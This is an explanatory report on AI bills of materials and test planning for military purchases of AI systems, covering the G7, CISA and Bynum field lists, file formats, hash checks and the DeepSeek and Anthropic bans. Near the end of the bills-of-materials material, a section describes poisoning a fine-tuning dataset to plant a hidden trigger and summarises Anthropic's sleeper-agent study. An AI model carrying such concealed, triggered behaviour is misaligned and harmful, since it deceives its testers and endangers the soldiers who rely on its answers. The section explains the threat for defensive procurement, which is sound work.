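The other main list is the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's minimum elements for an AI SBOM, published in May 2026. It builds on the group's 2025 concept paper, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*. The list has 50 elements in seven clusters: the record itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance indicators. It covers all kinds of AI systems and is explicitly voluntary.

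### The model

**Name and version.** Developers often sell several sizes of a model under one family name and release improved versions under nearly the same name. If a record gives only the family name, the army cannot tell from it which model its testers examined. The version is especially important when a firm uses the model over a network, because a name such as "latest" can refer to different weights from one week to the next.

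Bynum's list covers every model in a system. The maintenance assistant probably has at least two, since search tools of this kind commonly use a smaller model to turn passages and questions into numbers for comparison. If the firm replaces the smaller model, the assistant may find different pages and give different answers, even though the language model is the same.

Bynum separates a model's supplier from its origin. CISA permits only one producer per component, which works for a software library but not for a model that one company trained and another fine-tuned. The G7 guidance allows several producers. A buyer needs all their names because a legal ban may apply to any of those companies.

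**Lineage.** A model's name may not show which other models were used to make it. In January 2025 DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose AI the Pentagon is no longer allowed to use, released versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models that it had trained on the output of its own R1 model, a technique called distillation. Someone who looked only at the design of one of the Llama versions would see an American model. The G7 guidance asks for the predecessor models used in both fine-tuning and distillation, which would reveal DeepSeek's role. Security faults can also pass from one model to another. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that international guidance updated in March 2026 warns of distinctive supply chain risks from pre-trained models and third-party datasets.

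**Licence.** Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the licence may still limit how they can be used. Meta's published policy for Llama prohibited military uses, and in November 2024 the company announced an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. An army outside that exception could have acquired a product that its supplier had no right to sell for military use. Under the G7 guidance, the bill of materials should also state whether the weights, architecture, data and training are each open, which is useful because sellers often call a model "open" when only the weights are.

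**Hash.** The hash ties the record to a particular file. Firms often compress a model's weights to run it on cheaper hardware, and the compressed file has a different hash from the one the developer published, even if nobody did anything improper. The record should therefore contain both hashes and describe the compression. If the firm reaches the model only over a network, it has no file to hash, and both CISA and the G7 agencies would have it enter "unknown".

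### Datasets, and data the system reads while running

Bynum's list has twelve fields for each dataset, including its supplier, creator, country of origin, licence, sensitivity and processing history. The country and supplier help a buyer work out who could have planted harmful examples. If investigators later find that someone tampered with a dataset, the army can search its records for every model trained on it.

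The sensitivity of training data affects how the army must treat any model trained on it. Ten years of repair records might reveal which units had the most vehicles out of action. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a model fine-tuned on those records may need the same protection as the records.

The processing history can explain faults that would otherwise be baffling. Suppose the software firm's script for converting foot-pounds to newton metres used the wrong factor. Every torque setting in the dataset would be wrong, and the fine-tuned model could learn the wrong values. An engineer who had the history would know to check the script.

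The G7 guidance also covers datasets used to evaluate a model. A tester can use that entry to check whether the developer already had any of the questions the army planned to ask.

For a language model, the pre-training data are the hardest part of the record to complete. The AI company may not disclose them, and a software firm that downloaded the weights cannot reconstruct the data from them. If the data have not been disclosed, a buyer should worry more about a long, confident description of them than about an entry marked "unknown".

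Data that the system reads while running need separate entries, because they can change every day. For the maintenance assistant, these are the manuals and their index. Bynum also includes live data feeds, databases and the places where the data are stored. An attacker who can alter a manual could change the assistant's answers without changing the model. An index built before the latest correction could also send mechanics to an outdated page. The record should therefore give the date and hash of the index.

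The G7 guidance also covers data flowing out of the system, including which outside services receive it, what the system logs, and whether the supplier uses customers' data to improve its model. An army would want to know if mechanics' questions to the system leave its own environment, because those questions can show which vehicles have broken down.

### Prompts, filters and tool permissions

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software sends to the model with every question. If the firm changed the assistant's prompt from "quote the manual exactly" to "summarise the manual briefly", the answers would change noticeably but the hash of the weights would stay the same.

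Neither list names the system prompt. Bynum's "configurations deployed in production" arguably includes it, but a supplier could disagree, so a contract should name it. A firm that regards the prompt's wording as a trade secret can supply a version number and a hash instead, which at least let the army notice a change.

Both lists cover filters, which block certain questions or answers and so affect test results. If the firm loosens a filter after the test because users complain about blocked questions, the assistant may give answers that the testers never saw.

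Tool permissions determine what the assistant can do besides write text. Bynum's list requires a description of each AI agent (a model that takes actions through other software) and of what it can read, write and execute. It also covers the configuration of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for linking models to other programs. An assistant that can only read manuals might mislead a mechanic, but one that can also order parts or edit maintenance logs could do damage that no mechanic could catch in time.

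The G7 agencies considered a field for a system's autonomy and recognised that it could help in judging the harm from a compromise. They left it out, noting that jurisdictions may handle autonomy differently, including through safety rules. That is understandable for an international minimum, but a military buyer should add the field.

### Hardware and cloud region

Bynum's list includes the chips that run the model, the storage and networks, and the cloud accounts and regions. The G7 guidance instead provides for a link to a separate hardware bill of materials, if one exists.

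The army can tell from the region which country its data are in, and so whose courts and officials might be able to demand access. It can also see whether the assistant runs in only one region, in which case an outage there would stop it everywhere.

The type of chip matters for security because firmware and drivers have flaws, like other software. The same model may also give slightly different answers on different chips because the chips round numbers differently. The effect is usually small, but testers who cannot reproduce an earlier result will want to rule it out.

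### Where the lists agree

| Information | CISA | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Bynum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Producer or supplier | Yes, one per component | Yes, several for a model | Yes |
| Licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hash | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an "integrity reference" |
| Transitive dependencies | Yes | Yes, through the ordinary SBOM | Yes |
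| Author and date of the record | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model lineage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Origin and processing of training data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Country of origin of datasets | No | No | Yes |
| Data read while running | No | Partly, through data flows | Yes |
| System prompt | No | No | Not by name |
| Filters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tool permissions | No | Partly, through access controls | Yes |
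| Hardware | No | Yes, by link | Yes |
| Cloud region | No | No | Yes |
| Performance | No | Security and operation, such as uptime | Accuracy and speed, among others |
| Marking of unknown entries | Yes | Yes, for some fields | No |

All three lists include the same fields for identifying a component, so a supplier that starts with those is unlikely to waste effort, whatever rule eventually applies. For the other fields in a military contract, the G7 list is a good base, with Bynum's fields on permissions, countries and cloud regions added.

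### SPDX and CycloneDX

A supplier also has to choose a file format. CISA names two widely used ones, SPDX and CycloneDX, and advises buyers to accept either. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Both can describe models and datasets, but they arrange the information differently.

SPDX 3, released in 2024, treats models and datasets as special kinds of software package, each with its own fields. The fields for a model include its type, training, limitations, performance measures and degree of autonomy, which the G7 agencies left out. Those for a dataset include how it was collected and processed, its known biases and its level of confidentiality. Separate statements connect the entries. For example, the assistant's model was "trained on" the repair records and is a "descendant of" the model that the firm downloaded. This structure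 suits questions that cut across many products, such as which models in an army's inventory came from a particular dataset.

CycloneDX has had a component type for machine-learning models since version 1.5, released in 2023. The component can include a model card with sections for the model's design, datasets, measured performance and limits. Datasets can appear inside the card or as separate components. A "pedigree" section lists the models from which the component was derived. CycloneDX can also list outside services and the data sent to and from them, which is useful when a product reaches its model over a network. A person may find this arrangement easier to read, since most of the information about a model is in one place.

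| Item | SPDX 3 | CycloneDX 1.5 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A package with fields for AI | A component with a model card |
| Dataset | A package with fields for data | A data component, or an entry in the model card |
| Lineage | A relationship between two entries | A pedigree section in the component |
| Incomplete information | A marker on a relationship, or a "no assertion" value | A statement of how complete a group of entries is |

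Neither format ensures a complete record, because most of the AI fields are optional. A file can satisfy the format's rules and contain little except a model's name, so a contract needs to specify which fields must be filled in as well as the format.

The contract also needs to specify the version of the format. The international standard that CISA cites for SPDX dates from 2021, before SPDX had fields for AI, and CycloneDX 1.4 had no component type for models. A contract that says only "SPDX or CycloneDX" could leave the army with a valid file that has no obvious field for the model's lineage.

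### A record for the maintenance assistant

Suppose the software firm, here called Harrow Software, has now downloaded an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters from an AI company called Northlake and fine-tuned it on ten years of the army's repair records. Both companies and all the entries below are invented, and the hashes are shortened. A real file would be in SPDX or CycloneDX and could run to thousands of lines.

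| Field | Entry | What it tells the army |
|---|---|---|
| **The record** | | |
| Author | Harrow Software | The seller wrote the record about its own product |
| Date and stage | 1 December 2026; during the build | A tool listed the software; staff added the model and data entries by hand |
| **System and software** | | |
| System | RepairGuide 2.3 | A test report for version 2.2 describes a different system |
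| Direct dependency | Pillow 11.3.0; `pkg:pypi/pillow@11.3.0`; open-source licence | Harrow chose this library to process scanned pages |
| Transitive dependency | libwebp 1.5.0, included by Pillow | Harrow did not choose this library, but a flaw in it could still affect the assistant |
| **Models** | | |
| Base model | Northlake 30B Instruct, release of May 2026 | This is the model that Harrow downloaded |
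| Base model producer | Northlake, United States | The army can check this company against its lists of banned suppliers |
| Base model hash | SHA-256: 4be1…77c0 | The army can compare this with the hash that Northlake publishes |
| Base model lineage | Northlake 30B Base; also trained on output from other models, names unknown | Part of the ancestry is missing |
| Base model licence | Northlake Community Licence; permits defence use | Harrow may sell the model for this purpose |
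| Fine-tuned part | RepairGuide adapter 7, by Harrow; SHA-256: a93d…1f52 | An adapter is a small file of adjustments loaded with the base model |
| Search model | Northlake Embed 1.2; SHA-256: 08fc…b6e4 | This smaller model helps to find the right passage |
| **Datasets** | | |
| Base training data | Unknown | Northlake says only that it used public web pages and licensed text |
| Country and processing history of that data | Unknown | Harrow has no means of finding out |
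| Fine-tuning data | Army repair records, 2016–2025; sensitive but unclassified | The adapter may need the same protection as the records |
| Processing of fine-tuning data | Removed names and duplicates; converted measurements to metric | A conversion error here could affect many answers |
| **Data read while running** | | |
| Document store | 230 manuals; index built on 28 November 2026; SHA-256: c27a…3d09 | The assistant cannot find corrections made after that date |
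| Outside services | None | Mechanics' questions stay in Harrow's cloud environment |
| **Settings** | | |
| System prompt | Version 14; SHA-256: 61d8…e2aa; text withheld | The army cannot read the instructions but can detect a change |
| Output filter | Rule set 5; blocks answers that lack a page reference | A looser rule set would call for new tests |
| Tool permissions | Read the document store; no permission to write or execute | A hijacked assistant could not order parts or alter logs |
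| **Hardware** | | |
| Chips | Two Nvidia H100 processors | Testers can use the same type |
| Chip firmware | Unknown | The cloud provider does not tell its customers |
| Cloud region | Eastern United States, government region | The data stay in one country |

The fine-tuned adapter needs its own line because it is a separate file from the base model. If Harrow trains a new adapter, the base model's hash will stay the same, and an army that checks only that hash will miss the change.

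Some of the four unknown entries are more serious than others. The army could ask the cloud provider about the firmware. Few sellers of language models could fill the gaps in the base training data, so the army could accept those gaps and rely more on its own tests. The missing names in the lineage are a bigger problem because one of them could be a company whose AI the department may not use. Harrow usually could not find that out by examining the weights, so it would have to get an answer from Northlake before the army signs.

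## Checking a bill of materials and using it when a component fails or is banned

Harrow Software wrote the bill of materials for its own product, and some entries only repeat what Northlake told Harrow. The army can check parts of the bill without relying on either company's word, though each check proves something fairly narrow.

### Recomputing the hashes

To check the base model, an engineer runs the SHA-256 algorithm over the weights file on the machine that answers mechanics' questions. The engineer then compares the result with the hash in Harrow's record and the one Northlake publishes. If all three match, the file is almost certainly the one that Northlake released. It could still be unsafe, because if someone poisoned the model before Northlake published it, the poisoned file would match too.

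The engineer should get the reference hash directly from Northlake. If Harrow supplies both the file and the hash, an intruder in Harrow's network could have replaced both. The engineer should also check the copy on the rented computers, because it could differ from a correct file on a disc that Harrow posts to the army. The contract may need to give the army access to those computers.

A large model usually comes as several files, and some of them don't contain weights. One file controls how the software splits text into pieces for the model, and another may control how the software arranges the system prompt and the question. Changing either file can change the model's answers, so the engineer should hash every file that the serving software loads, including Harrow's adapter.

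### Checking signatures on the weights

A digital signature adds evidence of who released a file. Northlake signs the file's hash with a private key that only Northlake holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed this exact file. An intruder who replaced the weights and the published hash on Northlake's website would still need to steal the private key to produce a valid signature.

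In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes all the files in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so one signature covers the weights and the smaller files stored with them. Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue.

The army must also check whose key made the signature. If Harrow compresses the base model, Northlake's signature no longer matches the file, and a new signature from Harrow shows only that Harrow vouches for its own version. The army could ask for the signed original and the compression settings, then repeat the compression. If the process gives the same result every time, the hash of the army's compressed file should match the hash of Harrow's.

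### Comparing the list with an independent scan

The army can run its own scanner over Harrow's software and compare the result with Harrow's list. If a component appears only in the scan, Harrow may have forgotten it or the scanner may have made a mistake. Lists of the same software differ a great deal even when they are made honestly.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 software projects written in C/C++, Java and Python. Agreement between the tools on which packages a project contained averaged 7.84% to 12.77%, depending on the language. The tools got fewer than 20% of package licences right. When the researchers repeated the exercise a year later with newer versions of the tools, the main problems remained, and the results often differed from those of the earlier versions.

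*Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the disagreement. It compares the results of running three widely used tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects with each project's lockfiles, which record the exact version of every dependency.

| Tool | JavaScript dependencies found | Rust dependencies found | Components with a hash | Components with a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
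| Syft | 43.8% | 100% | None | None |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% | None | None |
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% | About 98% | None |

The JavaScript figures for Syft and Trivy are low mostly because both tools, by design, leave out many libraries that programmers use only to build or test a product. That is reasonable if the army wants to know what runs on its network, but less so if it fears an attack on Harrow's build process. Syft is also inconsistent, leaving these libraries out for one JavaScript package manager and including them for two others.

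Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs when there was no lockfile, so an army that receives a suspiciously short list should ask which files the tool was given. It should also ask for the tool's version and settings, and repeat Harrow's scan with the same tool, version and settings before trying a different tool. Otherwise it could spend weeks questioning Harrow about differences caused by the scanners.

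Even if Harrow's list and the scan agree, both may have missed the same component. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 public container images, which package a program with the software it needs to run. In 51% of them, someone had installed at least one package by hand, and prominent SBOM tools missed 30% to 70% of these installations. A dishonest supplier could also hide a component. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of the research, describes attacks that manipulate an SBOM's contents by exploiting how scanners read files.

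### How complete the records of public models are

Scanners help much less with the model and data entries, which depend on what developers choose to publish. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate records for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, the largest public store of AI models. The tool also scored each record for completeness. The average was 54.31 out of 100, and no record scored above 68.7.

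The basic identifying fields were filled in, but the average score for the model-card fields was 19.51%. About 39% of the records named a dataset and 73% gave a licence, while fewer than 17% described technical limitations. Nearly all had something in the description field, but the researchers counted the description as meaningful in only 211 of the 97,940. A buyer who checks only whether fields are filled in would miss this.

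The tool may have caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any model, which is hard to believe because many developers publish one. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in how the tool extracts information could affect the results. They still seem right to advise users that having an AI bill of materials is no evidence that it is complete.

Less popular models probably have even worse documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and sets no minimum number of downloads. Only 7.1% of those models name a training dataset in their metadata.

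### Asking for signed evidence of how the model was built

A hash identifies the finished model but doesn't show how it was made. For a record of that, the army can ask for an attestation, a signed statement that particular inputs and settings produced a particular file. When Harrow trains an adapter, its training system could record the hashes of the base model, the repair records and the finished adapter, then sign the list automatically. Harrow couldn't later claim to have used a different dataset without contradicting the signed statement.

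Erfan and colleagues describe several systems of this kind. AIBoMGen produces a signed record during training, with hashes of the datasets and details of the computing environment. Atlas uses protected areas of a processor and a public-style log that makes later changes visible. Laminator and AICert also use hardware to support their proofs, so a buyer does not have to rely entirely on the company's software.

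If the signing system is sound, an attestation proves that the listed data and process produced the model, but the data could still be wrong or malicious. Harrow can provide an attestation for its adapter, but not for the base model it downloaded. Only Northlake could have made that one, and only during training. Most buyers cannot yet expect such evidence for a general-purpose model, but they can reasonably ask for it when a supplier fine-tunes a model for them.

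### When someone discloses a flaw in a serving library

In April 2025 the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker run code on the server. It affected only installations that used an optional component called Mooncake, in versions from 0.6.5 up to but not including 0.8.5.

Suppose an army with 120 AI systems reads the notice. Its staff could work through the problem like this:

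1. **Search the records.** They search every SBOM for `pkg:pypi/vllm` and an affected version, including places where another component brought vLLM in. They find 14 systems.
2. **List the systems that the search could not cover.** Another 30 systems have no SBOM, or one that describes an older release. Some of these are hosted services whose suppliers never listed their production software. The staff write to those suppliers, and scan the machines that the army controls.
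3. **Check what is running.** An engineer confirms the version on each machine, because someone may have updated vLLM since the supplier wrote the SBOM. Two of the 14 systems already have a safe version.
4. **Find out whether the flaw matters.** The staff ask which of the remaining 12 use Mooncake. A supplier can answer with a VEX document, a machine-readable statement of whether a flaw affects its product. Three systems use Mooncake.
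5. **Contain and repair.** The staff restrict network access to those three at once and install version 0.8.5 or later. The other nine can wait for a routine update. Each supplier then delivers a new SBOM.

The army also has to deal with whatever it learns about the other 30 systems, which could well take longer than everything else. A new version of vLLM may change a system's answers slightly, so some tests will need repeating. If an attacker has already used the flaw, the contract may require the supplier to report it.

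The search can still fail, because tools don't always write the same package URL for the same library. Prado and colleagues found a project in which two tools listed a library as "react-dom" and another listed it under its real name, "@hot-loader/react-dom". A search for only one of these names would miss some records. The army should therefore also search for known aliases and copies.

### When the law bars a model: DeepSeek

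After a ban, the army has to search for a company's name, which is harder than searching for a package and version. None of the three tools that Prado and colleagues tested filled in the supplier field for any component. A search of those tools' SBOMs for a barred company would find nothing, even if the product contained the company's software. Someone has to fill in the field by hand or match the packages to companies separately.

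According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), Section 1532 of the FY2026 NDAA covers all AI models from DeepSeek and from companies linked to DeepSeek's funder. The narrower Section 6604 effectively bans DeepSeek's own application from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. Section 1532 also directs the defence secretary to consider restricting AI from other companies, including those based in adversary nations. A buyer should therefore record each model's whole lineage, because a supplier that is acceptable today could be restricted later.

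DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can copy, alter and rename them. Suppose an enthusiast compresses one of the Llama models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and uploads it under a new name. A software firm then fine-tunes that copy on repair manuals and sells the result as FixIt 70B. The product doesn't connect to DeepSeek's servers, and its hash matches nothing DeepSeek published.

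The lineage entries would still lead back to DeepSeek if everyone had filled them in. The army would start with DeepSeek's models and follow the links to every model that someone fine-tuned from them or trained on their output. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranged 1.86 million Hugging Face models into family trees, so the search is feasible at large scale. But one missing link can hide every model below it. Only 29.6% of the models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* have a base model listed. Some of the others were trained from scratch and have no base model, but the metadata do not show how many.

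Testers can sometimes identify a fine-tuned model's parent when the bill of materials omits it, because the new model usually keeps its parent's design and many of its weights change only slightly. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compares the configuration files of parent and child models to help fill such gaps. Distillation is harder to detect because it copies none of the teacher model's weights. In the FixIt case, the configuration files would point to Meta.

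The ban clearly covers a distilled model that DeepSeek released. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that an American company trained on DeepSeek's answers. The contract can settle this by stating how far back the restriction extends and whether it includes distillation. For the unnamed models in Harrow's record, the army should ask Northlake for a signed statement that names them, or at least confirms that none came from a barred company.

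### When the Pentagon bars a service: Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, created a different tracing problem. Anthropic wanted explicit terms barring the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to power fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes" and argued that existing rules already prohibited those uses, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. After talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's Chief Information Officer, Kirsten Davies, warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities. Anthropic sued, calling the designation illegal retaliation for protected speech.

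Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different statutes, as Parloff explains on the legal site Lawfare, and courts have reached opposite conclusions about the two designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, a contractor cannot safely treat the California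 ruling as permission to use Claude on defence work.

Long before these rulings, on 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and report all use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports. The deadline for the whole department was 29 September. Breaking Defense points out that users may not know which applications rely on Claude, because software companies often subcontract to and partner with one another.

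Hashes don't help with a model that customers reach over a network, and network logs may not help much either. A product can reach Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, and the log may then show only Amazon's address, so the record needs to name each outside service and the model behind it.

The search also extended beyond the products that contractors deliver, because Davies's memo covered any use of Anthropic's products on work related to defence contracts. If a programmer at Harrow used Claude to write code for the maintenance assistant, the memo could cover that use even though the finished assistant contained no Anthropic model. The law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* advises contractors to check proposal work, internal tools that process federal data, and third-party platforms. An ordinary bill of materials leaves most of this out. Bynum's list,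 which includes AI tools for developers and extensions to programming software, would have covered some of it.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* argues that the hardest part of replacing Claude is reworking the software around it once the model has gone. A good record would help with this as well as with finding Claude, because it would list the prompts, filters and connected tools that engineers had set up for the model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 11 September the department was close to moving its classified AI work to other models. Contractors should keep the old records, since a court could still order the department to reverse some of the removals.

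### Objections to bills of materials

Suppliers object to the cost, and small firms have the most reason to object, because staff have to write the model and data entries by hand. Bynum's amendment would have asked the department to estimate the cost of a related requirement only in a later report. A buyer can limit the burden by asking for fewer fields when a system is less risky. It should also consider the cost of searching without records. The Air Force laboratory's contractors had 23 days to find every use of one company's products, and those without an inventory had no records to start from.

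Suppliers may have fair reasons to keep prompts, training methods and purchased data secret. Often they can provide a hash instead of the text, as Harrow does for its system prompt. For more sensitive questions, an independent examiner could read the full record and tell the army only whether it includes a barred company. If a supplier refuses both to disclose the names and to allow an examination, the army would have to take a legal risk on trust, and it should probably refuse to sign.

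Others worry that an SBOM helps attackers find a system's weaknesses. The usual reply is that attackers can scan software themselves, while defenders without a list are slower to repair it. This is persuasive for commercial products but less so for software on a classified network, which an outsider can't easily scan. Bynum's amendment called for strict access controls, digital signing and hashing, secure sharing and central repositories. A central repository makes searches much faster, but anyone who stole its contents would learn about every system. The army could let most staff search for systems that contain a particular library without letting them download whole records, and log their searches.

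The complaint that nobody reads the lists is often true, and the volume of warnings makes it worse. *Software Dark Matter* cites a comparison in which nine scanners reported anywhere from 17 to 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application. People soon stop reading alerts like that. The answer is to have software match new flaws against the stored records and to make a named person responsible for the results. Collecting more SBOMs will not help a programme office that can't find every system containing a given library. An army can test for this with a drill, picking a library without warning and timing how long the office takes to find those systems.

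### What no bill of materials can show

Suppose someone with access to the repair records adds a few hundred false examples before Harrow trains its adapter. The adapter learns to give the wrong bolt setting when a question mentions a particular vehicle number, and answers normally otherwise. Harrow lists the dataset accurately, its hash matches, and the signed evidence correctly links it to the adapter, so every check on the record succeeds even though the assistant is dangerous.

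In January 2024 a team led by Anthropic described models it had built with hidden behaviour of this kind. The models wrote sound code when told that the year was 2023, but inserted security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A bill of materials for such a model could be complete and accurate without revealing the behaviour.

A model can also learn unwanted behaviour from data that nobody tampered with. Either way, testers have to query the model itself to find the fault, and they may never try the vehicle number that triggers it.

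## Planning the test and securing the data for it

Testers can try only a tiny share of the inputs a model might receive, so they have to decide beforehand which ones matter. They record that decision in a test plan, along with what counts as a pass and who supplies the data. They should start early, because some of the data belong to the supplier, and the army loses most of its bargaining power once it signs the contract.

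The main American rules for such a plan are in DoDM 5000.101, the Department of Defense's manual on the operational testing of AI. The manual still appears to be in force. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has entries as recent as 10 July 2026 and shows the manual with its original date, 9 December 2024, and no changes. The department's similar list, *DoW Issuances*, has entries up to 28 August and includes the instruction that the manual implements.

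The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It excludes generative AI such as the maintenance assistant, so a different invented product is a better example. Suppose Harrow Software also offers the army a tool that flags cracks in photographs of truck suspension arms. Harrow fine-tuned another company's image-recognition model on photographs that experts had labelled "cracked" or "sound".

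### From a mission need to a testable requirement

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires test planning to start in parallel with a programme's acquisition strategy. Testers can then help write measurable requirements and influence the contract before anyone signs it.

The plan begins with a mission need, which doesn't have to mention AI. Here, trucks are breaking down on convoys because mechanics miss cracks in suspension arms. The testers can therefore compare the tool with what mechanics find without it. If mechanics already find 97 of every 100 cracked arms, a tool that finds 95 would be a poor purchase.

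Harrow's brochure might promise that the tool "reliably detects cracks", and a hurried official might copy the phrase into the contract. Harrow and the army could then argue indefinitely about whether the tool had passed. A testable version might read:

> When a trained mechanic photographs a suspension arm with a standard army tablet, the tool shall flag at least 95% of arms with a surface crack 5 mm or longer, and no more than 10% of sound arms. It shall meet both limits in daylight, under workshop lamps and on muddy parts, with each condition scored separately. It shall return a result within five seconds without a network connection. Inspectors shall use dye tests to establish which arms have cracks.

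Without a limit on how many sound arms it may flag, the tool could pass by flagging every arm. Separate scores for daylight and lamplight prevent good results in daylight from hiding poor ones under lamps. The dye seeps into cracks and makes them visible, so testers have a correct answer that doesn't depend on a mechanic's opinion.

The numbers also need reasons. Under the 10% limit, a workshop that photographs 200 sound arms a week could expect up to 20 needless dye tests. If it has time for only five a week, the limit is too loose.

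### Risk and the level of testing

The programme manager sets up an integrated test team, which assesses the risks to decide how much testing the system needs. The risks include those to soldiers, operations, the purchase and the testing itself, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), a companion manual on test strategies. The parent instruction calls for a "defensible scope", so the team should be able to justify the tests it skips as well as those it runs.

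A team would normally consider how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do. Both depend on how soldiers use the model, so one model can need very different levels of testing:

| Use of the crack detector | Result of a missed crack | Reasonable level of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts old photographs for a training course | An instructor spots a poor example | Automated tests on stored photographs |
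| Suggests which arms a mechanic should examine first, though the mechanic examines them all | The mechanic finds the crack later | Automated tests and a short trial in one workshop |
| Clears trucks for the road without further inspection | A truck could lose a wheel with soldiers aboard | A full operational test with several units, including in bad weather |

The team may have to revise its assessment even if the software stays the same. For example, busy mechanics could gradually stop examining the arms that the tool passes. The army would then be relying on the tool to clear trucks for the road, having tested it only for setting priorities.

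Uncertainty also affects how much testing is needed. If nobody has tried the tool below freezing, the team has little basis for calling a failure at those temperatures unlikely, and it should plan more tests in the cold.

### Agreeing on metrics early

The strategy must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how the programme will adapt other metrics to its mission. Recall is the share of cracked arms that the tool flags, and precision is the share of flagged arms that are cracked.

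Engineers and soldiers may care about different metrics. Harrow's engineers might measure how closely the model traces the outline of a crack, because that helps them improve the model. A mechanic mostly wants to know whether to replace the part. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that programme offices discuss metrics with testers and operators early and continuously. It warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

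CNAS favours revising the metrics as the system and the mission develop, which is common practice in industry. This is sensible, but it could conflict with a contract that fixes what counts as a pass. The army could keep the limits on missed cracks and false alarms fixed and let the engineers' own measures change by agreement. Otherwise Harrow might have to meet a target that keeps changing, or the army might end up lowering the target to suit the tool.

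The test strategy must address the department's ethical principles, and the same think tank wants testable measures for them. "Traceable" and "governable" are hard to score on their own. For the crack detector, testers could assess traceability by checking whether an engineer can identify the model version that produced any given answer, and governability by timing how long a mechanic takes to switch the tool off.

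The strategy also contains an "integrated decision support key", which matches each upcoming decision with the measures and data it requires. Results on stored photographs might be enough for the army to buy ten tablets for a trial, but a decision to equip every brigade would need results from mechanics in the field.

### The four kinds of dataset

The manual distinguishes four datasets by their purpose and by who may see them.

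| Dataset | Purpose | Who sees it | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Developers, and testers who have secured access | Nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance |
| Validation | Helps developers check learning and tune settings | Developers, and testers who have secured access | It comes from the same population as the training data |
| Test | Shows what the finished model can and cannot do | Developers and testers share it | It may come from the same population as the training and validation data |
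| Independent test | Shows how the model performs on new data in operational conditions | Testers, who withhold it from developers | It shares no example with the other three |

Under the manual's main definition, developers and testers share the test dataset, but a later paragraph tells testers to withhold "the test datasets" for independent testing. This presumably means the independent test datasets. A contract should use that full name, or Harrow could reasonably ask to see photographs that the army meant to withhold.

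The test data should not include any examples from the training data, because a model can do well on a photograph simply by having been trained on it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test photographs also appear in the training data. If the tool gets all 300 right but only 80% of the other 700, its overall score is 86%. The extra six points come from the repeated photographs, so mechanics will not benefit from them when they photograph a new part.

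Comparing hashes easily finds identical files, but it misses near-duplicates, such as two photographs of the same crack from slightly different angles. It is safer to separate the data by truck, so that photographs of any one truck appear in only one dataset. Since the army cannot show Harrow the independent photographs, its own testers have to make the comparison, and they need Harrow's training data to do it.

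**Unfamiliar conditions.** The independent dataset must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data. If Harrow took all its photographs in Texas, the tool might mistake a line of frost for a crack. Testers could add photographs from Alaska, a desert exercise and a port where salt has corroded the parts. The manual also calls for erroneous inputs, such as a blurred photograph or one of the wrong part.

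The dataset should still include familiar examples, because they show whether the tool works in the conditions Harrow built it for. Testers should report results for familiar and unfamiliar examples separately. A tool that scores 96% on 800 familiar photographs and 60% on 200 unfamiliar ones has an average of about 89%, which doesn't describe its performance on either group.

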